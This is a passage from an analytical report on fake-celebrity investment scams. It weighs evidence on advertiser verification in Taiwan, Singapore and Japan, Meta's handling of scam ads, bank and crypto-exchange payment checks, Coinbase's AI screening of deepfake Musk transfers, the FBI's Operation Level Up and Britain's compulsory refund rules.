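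The government credits the fall in cases and losses to a combination of the sweep against fake investment ads, questions from bank staff at the counter, and fast alerts about suspicious accounts. The figures suggest that the banks helped. Cases fell by 83 per cent and losses by 89 per cent, so the average loss per case fell by about 35 per cent. Removing ads should reduce the number of victims, but there is no obvious reason why it would reduce the amount each remaining victim loses. Banks would reduce that amount by stopping a victim's second or third payment.

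Comparison with romance-led investment fraud can roughly separate the two effects, because that fraud doesn't start with an ad but its money passes through the same banks. Romance-led cases fell to 60 per cent of their starting level, while investment fraud cases fell to 17 per cent. If bank checks and account alerts explain the romance-led fall and reduced both frauds equally, something else must have removed 72 per cent of the remaining investment fraud cases and, by the same calculation, 80 per cent of the remaining losses.

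Measures against ads are the obvious possible explanation, but those estimates are probably too high. Some gangs may have switched from ads to dating apps, which would have kept romance-led fraud high. Scams by fake buyers, which don't depend on investment ads, also fell by 84 per cent, so other changes in Taiwan can evidently produce falls this large.

The timing is also mixed. Police figures for all types of fraud, converted here into daily averages, show an uneven decline.

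| Period | Average reported loss per day, all fraud |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | NT$400 million to NT$540 million (calculated) |
| March 2025 | NT$229 million |
| June 2025 | NT$297 million |
| Whole of 2025 | NT$245 million |
| March 2026 | NT$160 million |
| June 2026 | NT$157 million |

The March figures come from 黃's *打詐見效 刑事局：仍有虛擬金流、AI詐騙挑戰* (2026), the June figures from 三立新聞網's *最新打詐成果曝光！6月財損狂降47% 刑事局跨域「聯防阻詐5.5億」* (2026), and the 2025 total from 三立新聞網's *全台一年遭詐893億！警政署長曝1關鍵示警* (2026). Losses in May 2026 were 61 per cent below those in August 2024, and the later comparison gives 71 per cent. The estimate for August 2024 assumes that June fell between the two.

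Losses roughly halved between August 2024 and March 2025, when Meta's documents were already describing the effects of verification in Taiwan. They then rose by 30 per cent in three months with the rules still in force. The rise doesn't rule out an effect, because victims often pay for months before they realise they have been scammed, so people who reported in June may have answered an ad the previous year. The police's public statistics begin in August 2024, so they can't show whether losses that month were unusually high.

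Scammers may have switched to other kinds of fraud instead of stopping. Losses to shopping scams have risen more than eightfold since August 2024, but from a very low base, so the increase is only about NT$12 million a day. They now make up about 9 per cent of all fraud losses, or NT$14 million a day at June's rate. Losses to investment fraud fell by at least NT$170 million a day over the same period, so shopping scams offset only a small part of that fall.

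In October 2026, police said investment fraud was still causing heavy losses and that scammers had persuaded many victims to cash in insurance policies or mortgage their homes (三立新聞網's *不只騙光存款！詐團「逼解保單、抵押房產」狂撈39.3億 刑事局出手了* (2026)).

### Singapore and Britain

Singapore also requires platforms to verify advertisers. In February 2024, its police reported that scammers had reached more than 90 per cent of social media fraud victims through Facebook or Instagram. After Reuters asked about Meta's documents in late 2025, the authorities asked Meta for a formal explanation and said they would extend their existing orders, some of which require facial recognition to prevent impersonation of public figures.

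Losses to scams in Singapore fell to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, from more than S$500 million a year earlier (Chua, 2026, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*). The total covers scams of every kind, including a surge in fraud involving Pokémon cards. The fall of about 18 per cent could come from the ad rules, action by banks or ordinary variation. Taiwan's figures are broken down by type of fraud, which helps narrow the possible causes a little.

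Since 2021, Google has required most financial advertisers in Britain to show that the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's financial regulator, has authorised them. This check may have contributed to the 37 per cent fall in investment scam losses between 2021 and 2023 in the bank data described earlier. But losses then doubled between 2023 and 2025. Google's check didn't prevent that increase, perhaps because scammers could advertise on other platforms. The fake Keir Starmer and Martin Lewis ads, for example, both ran on Meta's platforms.

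Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 per cent of its advertisers worldwide. But it also removed hundreds of millions of scam ads in 2024, so verification doesn't keep every scammer out.

### Where the blocked ads went

Meta lets advertisers target several countries at once. If an affiliate budgets $1,000 a day for Taiwan and five other places, and Meta blocks the ads in Taiwan, the affiliate can still spend the whole $1,000 in the other five. In Meta's experiments, fraudulent ads decreased in Taiwan after the rules changed, but the system showed them to people elsewhere instead. A March 2025 document says that Meta had "redistributed/rerouted" the revenue to the remaining countries, and adds that this "would go for harm as well".

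Because of this displacement, the fall in Taiwan overstates the worldwide benefit, though nobody has measured by how much. The rerouted ads probably do somewhat less harm than they would have done in Taiwan, because the auction would have shown them to the people most likely to respond and now shows them to people less likely to. An ad with a Taiwanese celebrity may also be useless in Brazil. The affiliate would then have to make a new one, but generative AI has reduced the cost of doing so.

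The displacement would be too small to detect in other countries' loss figures. Even if Meta had rerouted all $342 million worth of rule-breaking ads from Taiwan, they would have added only about 2 per cent to the $16 billion it expected to earn worldwide from scams and banned goods in 2024, and that increase would have been spread over dozens of countries.

Meta staff concluded that unless the company enforced advertiser verification globally, it would be moving scams to other countries more than fighting them. Briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg made the same point and warned that regulators in those countries would probably crack down too. Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw the notes.

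Scammers can also move between platforms. Taiwan blocked the Chinese app Xiaohongshu in December 2025 after its operator refused to meet the government's security demands. By July 2026, fraud cases on the app were 80 per cent lower than a year earlier. That figure counts victims, but only on one app, so it can't show whether scammers reached the same people elsewhere.

### Cleaning up the Ad Library in Japan

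In 2024 Japan seemed likely to follow Taiwan. Its regulators were angry about ads for investment frauds and AI-made celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that they would make it verify every advertiser. Meta therefore ran the Ad Library searches described earlier, in which staff copied the regulators' searches and deleted the scam ads they found.

According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Staff described their work as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. By the end, they found fewer than 100 ads a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent member of the governing party told a Japanese news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not make verification compulsory.

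This kind of test can greatly overstate the fall in scam ads. Suppose there are 1,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual keywords find 300 of them. If Meta deletes those 300, the regulators see a fall of 100 per cent, but the real fall is 30 per cent. Stone said that when fewer scam ads appear in the library, there are fewer on the platform. That is true in this example too, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the regulators would still overestimate the fall. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called Meta's practice "regulatory theater".

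Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. Under the playbook, Meta would also offer voluntary verification a year before an expected law, ask for time to see whether it works, and extend it to "new and risky" advertisers after six months. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

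### What would worldwide verification cost Meta?

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that it could lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue by blocking any that stayed unverified. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be up to $7.9 billion a year. Staff thought Meta could introduce verification in any country within six weeks.

The $2 billion estimate is hard to reconcile with the only unit price in the documents. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser, and at $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks. The estimate must include either a very large number of accounts or substantial costs other than the checks. Stone said Meta didn't hire the company because its process took too long.

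The lost revenue is the larger cost, but losing the part that came from scammers would be a sign of success. Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud, close to the $7.9 billion at risk. But if the advertisers who disappeared were mostly small shops without the right papers, the checks would seriously hurt honest businesses. The documents described by Reuters don't show what share of them were scammers.

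Late in 2024 Meta considered voluntarily verifying all advertisers. Staff planned to announce this in the first half of 2025, but the company postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. It has since chosen a partial version, saying in March 2026 that verified advertisers should bring in 90 per cent of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70 per cent (PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams across Facebook, WhatsApp* (2026)). The figure for 2024 was 55 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent of revenue would come from low-risk small businesses, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns*.

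A target set in revenue leaves a large gap, because ten per cent of Meta's current revenue is about $20 billion, more than it once expected to earn in a year from scams and banned goods. Meta could in principle reach the target without verifying a single scammer. The outcome depends on how well it judges which businesses are low-risk, and it has often judged advertisers leniently.

On 19 November 2026 Sezen Yeşil, Meta's head of public policy for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said that the company had verified 50 per cent of its advertisers (Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026)). Half of the accounts that can buy ads have therefore not passed a check. Meta is not necessarily behind schedule, because large advertisers bring in most of the money.

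Meta also applies the rules unevenly across countries. In October 2025 it began requiring verification in Thailand from advertisers who meet its risk criteria, including those whose global campaigns reach Thai users (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). An affiliate who fails the check there can presumably still advertise in countries without the requirement, as happened with Taiwan.

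### The European Commission's finding

The European Commission could reduce displacement more than any single country could, because its rules cover 27 countries. In its preliminary finding of 3 December 2026, it named advertiser verification as one way for Meta to meet its duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, but it did not order Meta to verify every advertiser. It also noted that Meta had identified scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and that the risk had stayed largely the same.

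Meta "firmly" rejected the finding. It said that in a year it had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. It also said it already uses advertiser verification and AI tools against "celeb bait", ads that misuse a famous face (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). Stone added that Meta had removed 92 per cent of the ads before anyone reported them (Markovic, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, 2026).

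All of these measure activity. The 92 per cent is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it leaves out every scam ad Meta never found. An ad can also reach many people before anyone reports it.

The other 8 per cent comes to about 13 million ads. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian group that the EU recognises as a trusted source of reports, estimated that its reports led Meta to remove about 5.9 million ads in 2025, including some for illegal gambling (SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026)). If Meta counts those ads the same way, one small organisation prompted nearly half of the removals that followed a report. Debunk.org estimated the ads' combined reach at 2.34 billion, or about 400 views each before Meta removed them.

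The Commission also suggested that Meta exchange warnings about suspected scams with banks. That could let them measure losses as well as removals. If a bank knew which landing pages Meta had linked to a scam ad, it could check whether customers who paid the scammers had come from that ad, and compare how much they sent before and after Meta removed the ad.

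## Which payment checks stop the money?

Warnings from Meta would help a bank only if the bank could act on them before the customer's money was gone. In the long form of the scam, the money passes through several companies before reaching the call centre, and most of them have some chance to stop it.

### The route

Annika Gustafson's money went straight from her bank to a crypto exchange, after an attempt to pay through Wise had failed.

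Other victims in OCCRP's investigation paid by card or through payment firms, and shell companies used false invoices to help move the money on. An invoice lets a shell company explain to its bank why a stranger has sent it money.

| Where the money is | Who can stop it | How | How scammers get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's bank account or card | The victim's bank | Payee name check, warning, hold, limit | Coach the victim, or switch to another bank |
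| A payment firm or a shell company's account | That firm or bank | Freeze or close the account | Move the money on quickly and open another company |
| The victim's account at a crypto exchange | The exchange | Risk score, questions, blocked wallet addresses | Use a new address or another exchange |
| The scammers' wallet | Police, or the issuer of a stablecoin | Freeze or seize the tokens | Swap them for a cryptocurrency that has no issuer |

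The firms in the second row have the least reason to look closely, since some earn high fees from the call centres. Once cryptocurrency has left an exchange, the victim usually can't reverse the payment. The victim's own bank and exchange are therefore the most promising places for a check.

### What the victim's bank can do

A payee name check compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account, and warns them if the two differ. It works well against a criminal who poses as someone the victim already pays, such as a builder or a solicitor. But in a fake-celebrity scam the names often match. Gustafson's Wise account was in her own name, and an exchange's account is in the exchange's name. If the money goes to a shell company, the agent can tell the victim the company's real name and call it a payment partner.

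Britain's largest banks have run these checks since 2020, yet investment scam losses in British bank data doubled between 2023 and 2025. Losses might have risen more without the checks, but no comparison group exists to test this.

Banks also show fraud warnings, but customers see general ones on so many genuine payments that they probably stop reading them. A tailored warning uses what the bank knows about the payment. Before a first transfer to a crypto exchange, for example, the bank could ask whether an adviser suggested the transfer, whether that adviser can see the customer's screen, and whether anyone has told the customer what to say to the bank.

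The last question might have helped Gustafson, whose agent had coached her to distrust the bank. A general warning would have made him look right. But her bank apparently asked nothing, so we can't tell from her case whether a better question would have worked.

A hold delays a payment for hours or days. Even a short hold may be enough to stop a payment to a giveaway livestream, because the offer ends with the stream and nobody phones the viewer afterwards. In longer scams, the scammer can call the victim again during the delay, so a hold is more useful if the bank also talks to the customer during that time.

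In Taiwan, where bank staff question customers, the average loss per case fell 35 per cent for investment fraud but only about 10 per cent for romance-led investment fraud. If the banks' questions caused the larger fall, they must have worked much better on people who had answered an ad than on people who thought they were in a relationship. That is plausible, since someone in love has more reason to distrust a bank clerk, but the rules on ads changed over the same period and may have affected which people were still being defrauded.

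The bluntest check is a limit on transfers to crypto exchanges. It doesn't require the bank to recognise a scam or the customer to believe a warning. Judy Skene, the victim in Ontario, lost about $900,000 over several months. With a cap of $10,000 a month, a victim like her could send at most $60,000 in six months from one bank. The cap would also stop honest customers from sending more than $10,000 a month.

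Scammers can get around a cap by having the victim open accounts at several banks, or by avoiding bank transfers altogether. *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025) reports that some victims of crypto investment fraud buy cryptocurrency at kiosks, and that in some cases couriers have collected cash or gold bars from victims' homes. A transfer limit is unlikely to deter victims who have been persuaded to hand over gold. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, mostly from other kinds of fraud, but the losses came to $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

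### Why the second payment matters more

The Sapphire Network's records suggest that a bank could let the first deposit through and still prevent most of the loss, because nearly all the money came from later payments. Blocking the first $250 would save the average victim about $8,300 if it ended the scam, compared with $8,050 for blocking every payment after it.

The first deposit is also much harder to recognise as fraud, because $250 is an ordinary amount to spend. By the second or third payment, the bank may see sums growing quickly, or a new loan leaving the account soon after it arrives. If the bank blocks the first deposit, the victim can try another card. Many people would have stopped after that deposit anyway, so blocking it saves them only $250.

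Suppose a bank's customers make 100,000 payments of around $250 to new payees in a month, 100 of them to scammers. They also make 2,000 payments of more than $5,000 to new payees, 50 of them to scammers. If the bank questions everyone making these payments, it interrupts 1,000 customers for each victim it finds among the small payments, but only 40 for each victim among the large ones. These numbers are invented, but any bank could calculate its own.

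Stopping later payments also costs the call centre more than blocking the first deposit. The network owes the affiliate no commission if a bank blocks the first deposit, but by the time of the later payments it has already paid about $1,000 for a victim who brought in $250.

In the worked example of the network's finances, the network would stop making a profit if checks stopped about 48 per cent of all follow-up money or 53 per cent of first deposits. A bank has a much better chance of stopping the required share of follow-up money than of first deposits, but no bank could do it alone because the network's victims use many banks.

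Waiting has one serious risk. The second payment may be the victim's life savings, so the bank has to be ready to stop it.

### Coinbase and the fake Musk stream

A giveaway stream that imitated Tesla's broadcast on 15 October 2026 tested Coinbase's payment checks. Viewers saw a synthetic Elon Musk, a QR code and a promise to double whatever they sent. Hundreds of Coinbase customers tried to pay.

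Ordinary security could not stop these transfers because the customers had approved them themselves. Coinbase therefore had to judge whether the payment made sense. CoinLab's *Coinbase says AI blocked $4.7M in deepfake Musk scam transfers* (2026) describes the first of two steps as a risk score for each outgoing transfer. Signs of a giveaway, imitation of a known brand or a recently created wallet address raised the score.

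An AI agent then took over the risky transfers. It explained to customers how this kind of scam works and asked them about the offer. According to Colliander, Coinbase had never trained the agent on this type of scam, and no employee took part between the first flagged transfer and the last.

Coinbase says the system stopped $4.7 million, about 91 per cent of the money that customers tried to send. That would put the total at about $5.2 million, of which roughly $465,000 got through. Arntz (2026) points out in *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto* that Coinbase has not said how much actually reached the scammers. No one outside the company has checked Coinbase's figure.

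The $4.7 million is money that never left customers' accounts, so it is closer to an outcome measure than a count of blocked ads. But its accuracy depends on how attempts are counted. Suppose a customer tries to send $10,000, is stopped, tries again with $5,000 and then gives up. Adding up the attempts gives a saving of $15,000, although the customer never meant to send more than $10,000.

Repeat attempts could help explain why the total is so large. Divided among "hundreds" of customers, it averages between about $5,000 and $26,000 each, a lot to send to a stranger's wallet on impulse. The fake Musk stream that DFRLab examined in June 2024 took in just over $50,000 from all its victims in two hours. Coinbase's customers alone tried to send about 100 times as much to the 2026 stream. That stream may have had a far larger audience, and a few rich customers could account for much of the difference.

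Without the check, few of these people would have changed their minds in time, because most had already decided to pay and a cryptocurrency transfer takes effect quickly. It is therefore safer here than in most fraud prevention to assume that a stopped payment would otherwise have gone through. But a customer whom Coinbase stopped could have paid from another exchange, and Coinbase would still have counted the money as saved. Those payments would not appear among Coinbase's own transfers, although anyone who knew the scammers' wallet addresses could look for them on the public ledger.

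The remaining 9 per cent could have come from transfers the risk score missed or from customers who ignored the agent. Coinbase has not published the split, so it is unclear whether better detection or a firmer block would help more.

Coverage of the case also gives no figure for false alarms. Suppose customers made 100,000 transfers in those two hours and 500 went to the scammers. A system that caught 91 per cent of the 500 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would stop 455 scam payments and 995 honest ones, so about two honest customers would be questioned for every victim. Having employees question them would be expensive. An AI agent would make it cheap for the exchange, but customers would still have to wait.

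Once an exchange knows a scammer's wallet address, it can block every later transfer to it without judging each customer's story. Coinbase did this in July 2020, long before it had an AI agent. Hackers had taken over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others and promised to double people's bitcoin. Coinbase stopped more than 1,000 customers from sending them money, but the hackers still received an estimated $121,000, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). Scammers can get around a blocklist by creating new addresses for free. They can change the QR code during a stream, and a call centre can give each victim a different address. This is probably why Coinbase now treats a new address as suspicious in itself.

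Coinbase's agent also had an easier task than Gustafson's bank would have had in the call-centre scam. The agent only had to counter a video, whereas a man had been phoning Gustafson for months and could call her again as soon as the bank hung up.

### Operation Level Up

In January 2024 the FBI launched Operation Level Up, with support from the US Secret Service, to find people who are being defrauded in crypto investment scams and alert them.

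Investigators begin with wallets that hold money from fraud. Cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, so they can trace the money back to the exchange it came from, which can help identify the customer. Agents then email the victim and follow up by phone. Jason Merz, a Baltimore agent quoted in WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*, has even called people at work.

Supervisory Special Agent Julia MacBeth told reporters that agents who contact victims are trying to "disrupt everything that they believe is true". About three-quarters of the people the agents reach don't know that they are victims. Any warnings these people had seen from their banks and exchanges had not convinced them.

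The operation has notified more than 8,000 people, with claimed savings of more than $500 million. Earlier totals, including one from a Justice Department report summarised by the law firm Orrick (2025), allow the claim to be tracked over time.

| Period | People notified | Unaware of the scam | Claimed savings | Savings per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to January 2025 | 4,300 | About 75% | $285 million | $66,000 |
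| January 2024 to February 2025 | 5,000 | 76% | $318 million | $64,000 |
| January 2024 to June 2025 | 6,475 | 77% | $401 million | $62,000 |
| Calendar 2025 only | 3,780 | 78% | $225.9 million | $60,000 |

The first and last rows add up to 8,080 people and $511 million, which is at least consistent with what the FBI now claims.

But the FBI's savings are additional funds that people "had planned to send to the scammers", according to Special Agent David Paniwozik. The FBI presumably learns of these plans from the victims. Coinbase, by contrast, stopped transfers that customers had already tried to make.

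Some of those intended payments were very large. The FBI's examples from 2025 include a man about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account, a woman selling her house to invest $500,000 and someone borrowing $400,000. Another victim, in an FBI story republished by Texas Border Business, had planned to invest a further $1 million. Just 226 plans of that size would account for the whole 2025 figure. A lender might have turned some of these people down anyway, and a relative or a bank might have stopped others.

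The estimate could also be too low, because a victim can tell the FBI only about the next payment, and the scammers would probably have asked for another after that. Gustafson, for example, had no plan to take out a loan when she made her first deposit.

Average losses provide a rough check on the claimed savings. If all the savings in 2025 came from the 78 per cent who were unaware, they avoided losing about $77,000 each. Americans who complained of crypto investment fraud that year lost about $117,000 each. The claim would fit if the FBI typically called after the victim had lost about $40,000 and every call ended the scam. It is reasonable to assume the calls came at about that point, but not that every call ended the scam.

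A victim whom WMAR-2 News calls Karen first put $2,000 into a platform recommended by someone she had met on a messaging app. When the FBI emailed to say that it thought someone was scamming her, she took the email for a scam, and she eventually put in more than $3 million. Her suspicion was understandable, because the FBI has warned of AI-made videos in which a senior FBI leader appears to send people to a copy of its complaints website. Even victims who have reported a scam don't always stop dealing with the scammers, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up*.

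The savings figure for Baltimore may also have been calculated by multiplying the number of local victims by a national average. By February 2025, the Baltimore office had identified about 100 victims, with savings of about $6.5 million, or $65,000 each. The national average was then $64,000. The match could be a coincidence, but averages that include a few plans for $1 million should vary a lot between groups of only 100 people.

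The FBI's annual report gives no method for the estimate and no comparison group. A fair comparison is possible because some victims take much longer to reach than others. Investigators already watch the scammers' wallets, so they could compare what people sent in the month after a successful call with what similar people sent while agents were still trying to reach them. People who don't answer the phone may differ from those who do, but the comparison would still be better evidence than a plan.

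Even if the estimate is right, the operation is small compared with the fraud. It notified 3,780 people in a year when the FBI received about 62,000 complaints of crypto investment fraud, and the savings equal about 3 per cent of the reported losses. Reported losses to all investment fraud rose from $4.57 billion in 2023 to $6.57 billion in 2024 and $8.65 billion in 2025. Adding $226 million to the 2025 total would raise that year's increase only from 32 per cent to 35, so national totals can't confirm or refute the estimate.

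Also, many of the victims had lost money to romance-led fraud rather than to celebrity ads. The method should work for both kinds of scam once the money is in cryptocurrency, if the exchange cooperates. The obscure exchange that received Gustafson's money might not have cooperated.

Money is not the only thing at stake in these calls. In 2025, agents referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention.

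### Freezing money that has already left

If nobody stops the payment, police can still ask the receiving bank to freeze the account. An FBI team does this, and contacts the next bank if the money has moved on. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, of which banks froze $679 million, or 58 per cent.

We can infer little about fake-celebrity scams from that success rate. Most of the team's cases have traditionally involved criminals who trick a business by email into paying the wrong account. Of the 642 cases in 2025 with a victim aged 60 or over, only 64 concerned investments. A business may notice the missing money within days, but an investment victim may notice nothing for months, by which time the money is gone. The $679 million was also only about 3 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

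However, a freeze can protect the next victim. In March 2025 the FBI's team had a bank freeze an account to which an older person in Missouri had wired $1.3 million for a house. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank knew about the earlier fraud and alerted the sender's bank, which recalled the wire. Call centres that route many victims' payments through one shell company could lose later payments in the same way, at least until they set up another company.

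Some cryptocurrency can be frozen too. A stablecoin is a token tied to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar, and the company that issues it can block transfers of the tokens held at a particular address. Bitcoin has no issuer, so scammers can escape a freeze if they swap their stablecoins for bitcoin before the company acts.

By February 2026 the US government's Scam Center Strike Force, which pursues scam compounds in Southeast Asia, had frozen and seized more than $580 million in cryptocurrency, according to the IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency from Chinese transnational criminals* (2026). That equals about 8 per cent of what Americans reported losing to crypto investment fraud in 2025, although some of it may have been stolen earlier. The seizures reduce victims' losses only if the money is returned, and the authorities must first work out whose it was.

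Victims the FBI calls rarely get their money back. James Barnacle, a deputy assistant director, told reporters in February 2025 that the sums the bureau froze and seized were "very, very small" compared with the losses. Merz had called about 60 victims when he spoke to WMAR-2 News, and one had recovered money.

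## Does making banks or platforms pay for losses reduce fraud?

Scammers rarely return the money, so a victim's best hope of a refund is often a law that makes a bank or platform pay. Such a law might also reduce fraud by giving these firms a reason to prevent losses.

### The case for making firms pay

The economic argument is that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi applied this idea to accidents in 1970, and it applies equally well to fraud. A firm that bears none of the loss will spend too little on prevention, although its reputation gives it some reason to act.

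Splitting fraud losses between firms weakens each firm's incentive to prevent them. Suppose a bank can buy three fraud checks for £1 million each, which would prevent £5 million, £3 million and £1.5 million of fraud. Each check prevents more fraud than it costs, so a bank that bears the whole loss would buy all three. A bank that bears half would save only £750,000 from the third and wouldn't buy it. A bank that bears nothing has no financial reason to buy any.

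An advertising platform can act before the victim has heard of the investment. In the worked example of a thousand leads, affiliates can spend at most $71,000 on ads, while victims pay in about $650,000, so victims lose at least nine dollars for each dollar spent on ads. If a platform had to cover 11 per cent of those losses, it would earn nothing from the ads.

Liability would also change which advertisers are worth accepting. If Meta had to pay the full loss, it would lose money on any advertiser with more than an 11 per cent chance of running this kind of scam. If it had to pay half, the threshold would be 22 per cent. Meta's threshold for a ban was 95 per cent. But an 11 per cent threshold would hurt honest businesses, because about eight in nine advertisers just above it would be genuine.

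This calculation holds only if someone can trace each loss to an ad. Often nobody can, which is one reason governments have started by making banks pay for losses.

### Britain's compulsory refunds

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days and recovers half from the firm that received the money. The bank can deduct up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. It can also refuse customers who took too little care, unless a vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. In June 2026 Britain was still the only country with compulsory refunds of this kind, according to Seers (2026), in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*.

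Before the new rules, many large banks already gave refunds under a voluntary code. The rules made the biggest difference to firms that received stolen money, because those firms had generally paid nothing. A bank that opens an account for a scammer's shell company now has a financial reason to find out what the company does.

However, the rules exclude several of the usual ways money moves in a fake-celebrity scam. They don't cover card payments, transfers abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts. If Annika Gustafson had lived in Britain, her bank would not have had to refund the money she sent to a crypto exchange.

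Lipson's *Investment scams surge* describes a British case that falls partly within the refund rules. Kate, a retiree in Yorkshire, saw an Instagram deepfake of the politician Nigel Farage and phoned the number it gave. She paid £200 by credit card, which the rules don't cover. She then tried to send £17,000 but began to have doubts, and her bank stopped the payments at her request. If that money had gone through, her right to a refund would have depended on where the receiving account was and who held it.

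Data from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rules, give an idea of how much of the losses the rules don't cover. Customers made about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months, of which 301,500 were in scope (PSR, 2026). Firms refunded £316 million, or 88 per cent of the in-scope losses. That implies in-scope losses of about £240 million a year, less than half the losses British banks recorded from all authorised push payment fraud in 2025.

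Victims must also report the scam within 13 months. Refundee, a company that represents fraud victims, found that victims in 594 of its investment cases took up to 18 months on average to report. Its clients may have had unusually long or difficult cases, but the deadline could still exclude many people who spent a year watching fake profits grow.

### Did fraud fall in Britain?

The PSR commissioned Frontier Economics to evaluate the first year. Frontier's *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) estimates that the value of scams sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, was 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Frontier dated each scam by when the victim paid and counted only those reported within six months, to compare earlier and later months fairly.

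The six-month limit leaves out many investment scams because victims take so long to discover them. Frontier therefore says it can't yet judge the trend in investment fraud. It suggests these scams probably fell at least as much as the others, since banks have more to lose from large claims. But investment scams may be harder to stop, because an agent can coach the victim for months.

It is also uncertain how much of the 21 per cent the refund rules caused. Every firm came under them on the same day, so Frontier had no unaffected firms to use as a comparison. It instead compared firms that had started with different amounts of fraud. The rate fell by 52 to 94 per cent at the five firms that had received the most stolen money relative to their size. At the five that had received the least, it fell by at most 23 per cent, and at some it didn't fall.

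Frontier takes this as a sign that the rules worked, because the worst firms had the most to lose. But some of the difference would probably have appeared without the rules. For example, a small payment firm's rate would have dropped if one gang had used it heavily in 2023 and then left. Frontier's interviews are better evidence. Firms said the rules had led them to introduce, or introduce sooner, payment holds, closer monitoring of incoming money and other checks.

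The timing also makes it harder to credit the rules with the fall in losses. Losses in the first half of 2024, before the rules took effect, were already 18 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. Firms may have been preparing, since the PSR had settled the rules in December 2023, but losses could also have fallen for other reasons. Frontier concludes that the rules caused the fall "at least partially". The PSR is less careful in its own announcement and says the whole £73 million fall was "due to the policy".

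Meanwhile, losses grew on routes the rules don't cover. Losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses on payments to crypto exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Some of this increase probably came from scammers moving away from covered payments, which fake-celebrity scammers were well placed to do because they already used both routes. But crypto losses had been rising since spring 2023, well before the refunds began.

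Frontier estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so a £73 million fall leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The benefit would be £18 million higher if late-reported scams fell in line with the rest, and £39 million lower if the rules caused the entire rise in foreign transfers. With both adjustments, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the rules were worthwhile because it expects that fraud would have grown without them. The calculation doesn't count refunds as a benefit because they only move the loss from victims to banks.

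In the first half of 2026, authorised push payment losses rose by 22 per cent to £316 million and cases rose by 25 per cent, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for £126.3 million, already 57 per cent of the total for all of 2025. Victims got back 65 per cent of all push payment losses.

These figures come from UK Finance, which counts a case when the bank closes it. If investment victims take about 18 months to report, a typical investment case in the 2026 figures began in the second half of 2024, around the time the refunds started, and most of the record investment losses in 2025 would date from before then. Neither figure can show whether the rules reduced investment fraud.

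The delay is a weaker explanation for the rise in other scams. Purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, made up 69 per cent of cases in early 2026, and their victims usually notice within weeks. Frontier's data, which end in September 2025, show the number of scam payments rising again that spring and summer. The fall Frontier measured may therefore have been partly temporary.

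### Do refunded customers take less care?

The main objection to refunds is moral hazard, meaning that people who expect someone else to cover a loss may do less to avoid it. Customers might ignore a bank's warning, or invent a scam and claim the money.

British firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer had taken too little care, but firms told Frontier that this test is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. One firm used it to reject more than a quarter of its cases, while others never used it. Firms also rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value as invented, though a few suspect there are more invented claims than they can prove.

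Consumers' awareness of the refund rules is better evidence. Only 24 per cent knew about the rules in January 2025, so the rest can hardly have relied on them. The rules were only three months old then, so awareness may have grown since.

In 2023, members of the old voluntary code refunded 68 per cent of what their customers lost, compared with 17 per cent at most other firms. Yet average losses were nearly four times lower on transactions that the code covered. They should have been higher if refunds made people much more careless. The code's members were mostly big banks with better fraud controls, so this doesn't rule out moral hazard, but any effect was too small to outweigh the controls.

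Moral hazard should be weakest in investment scams. Kate thought she was making an investment and had no reason to count on a refund. Someone who buys concert tickets from a stranger is more likely to think about the risk and take it anyway. The 25 per cent rise in cases in 2026 could reflect that kind of carelessness, but an increase in fake sellers could also explain it.

### Australia makes firms pay only if they fail

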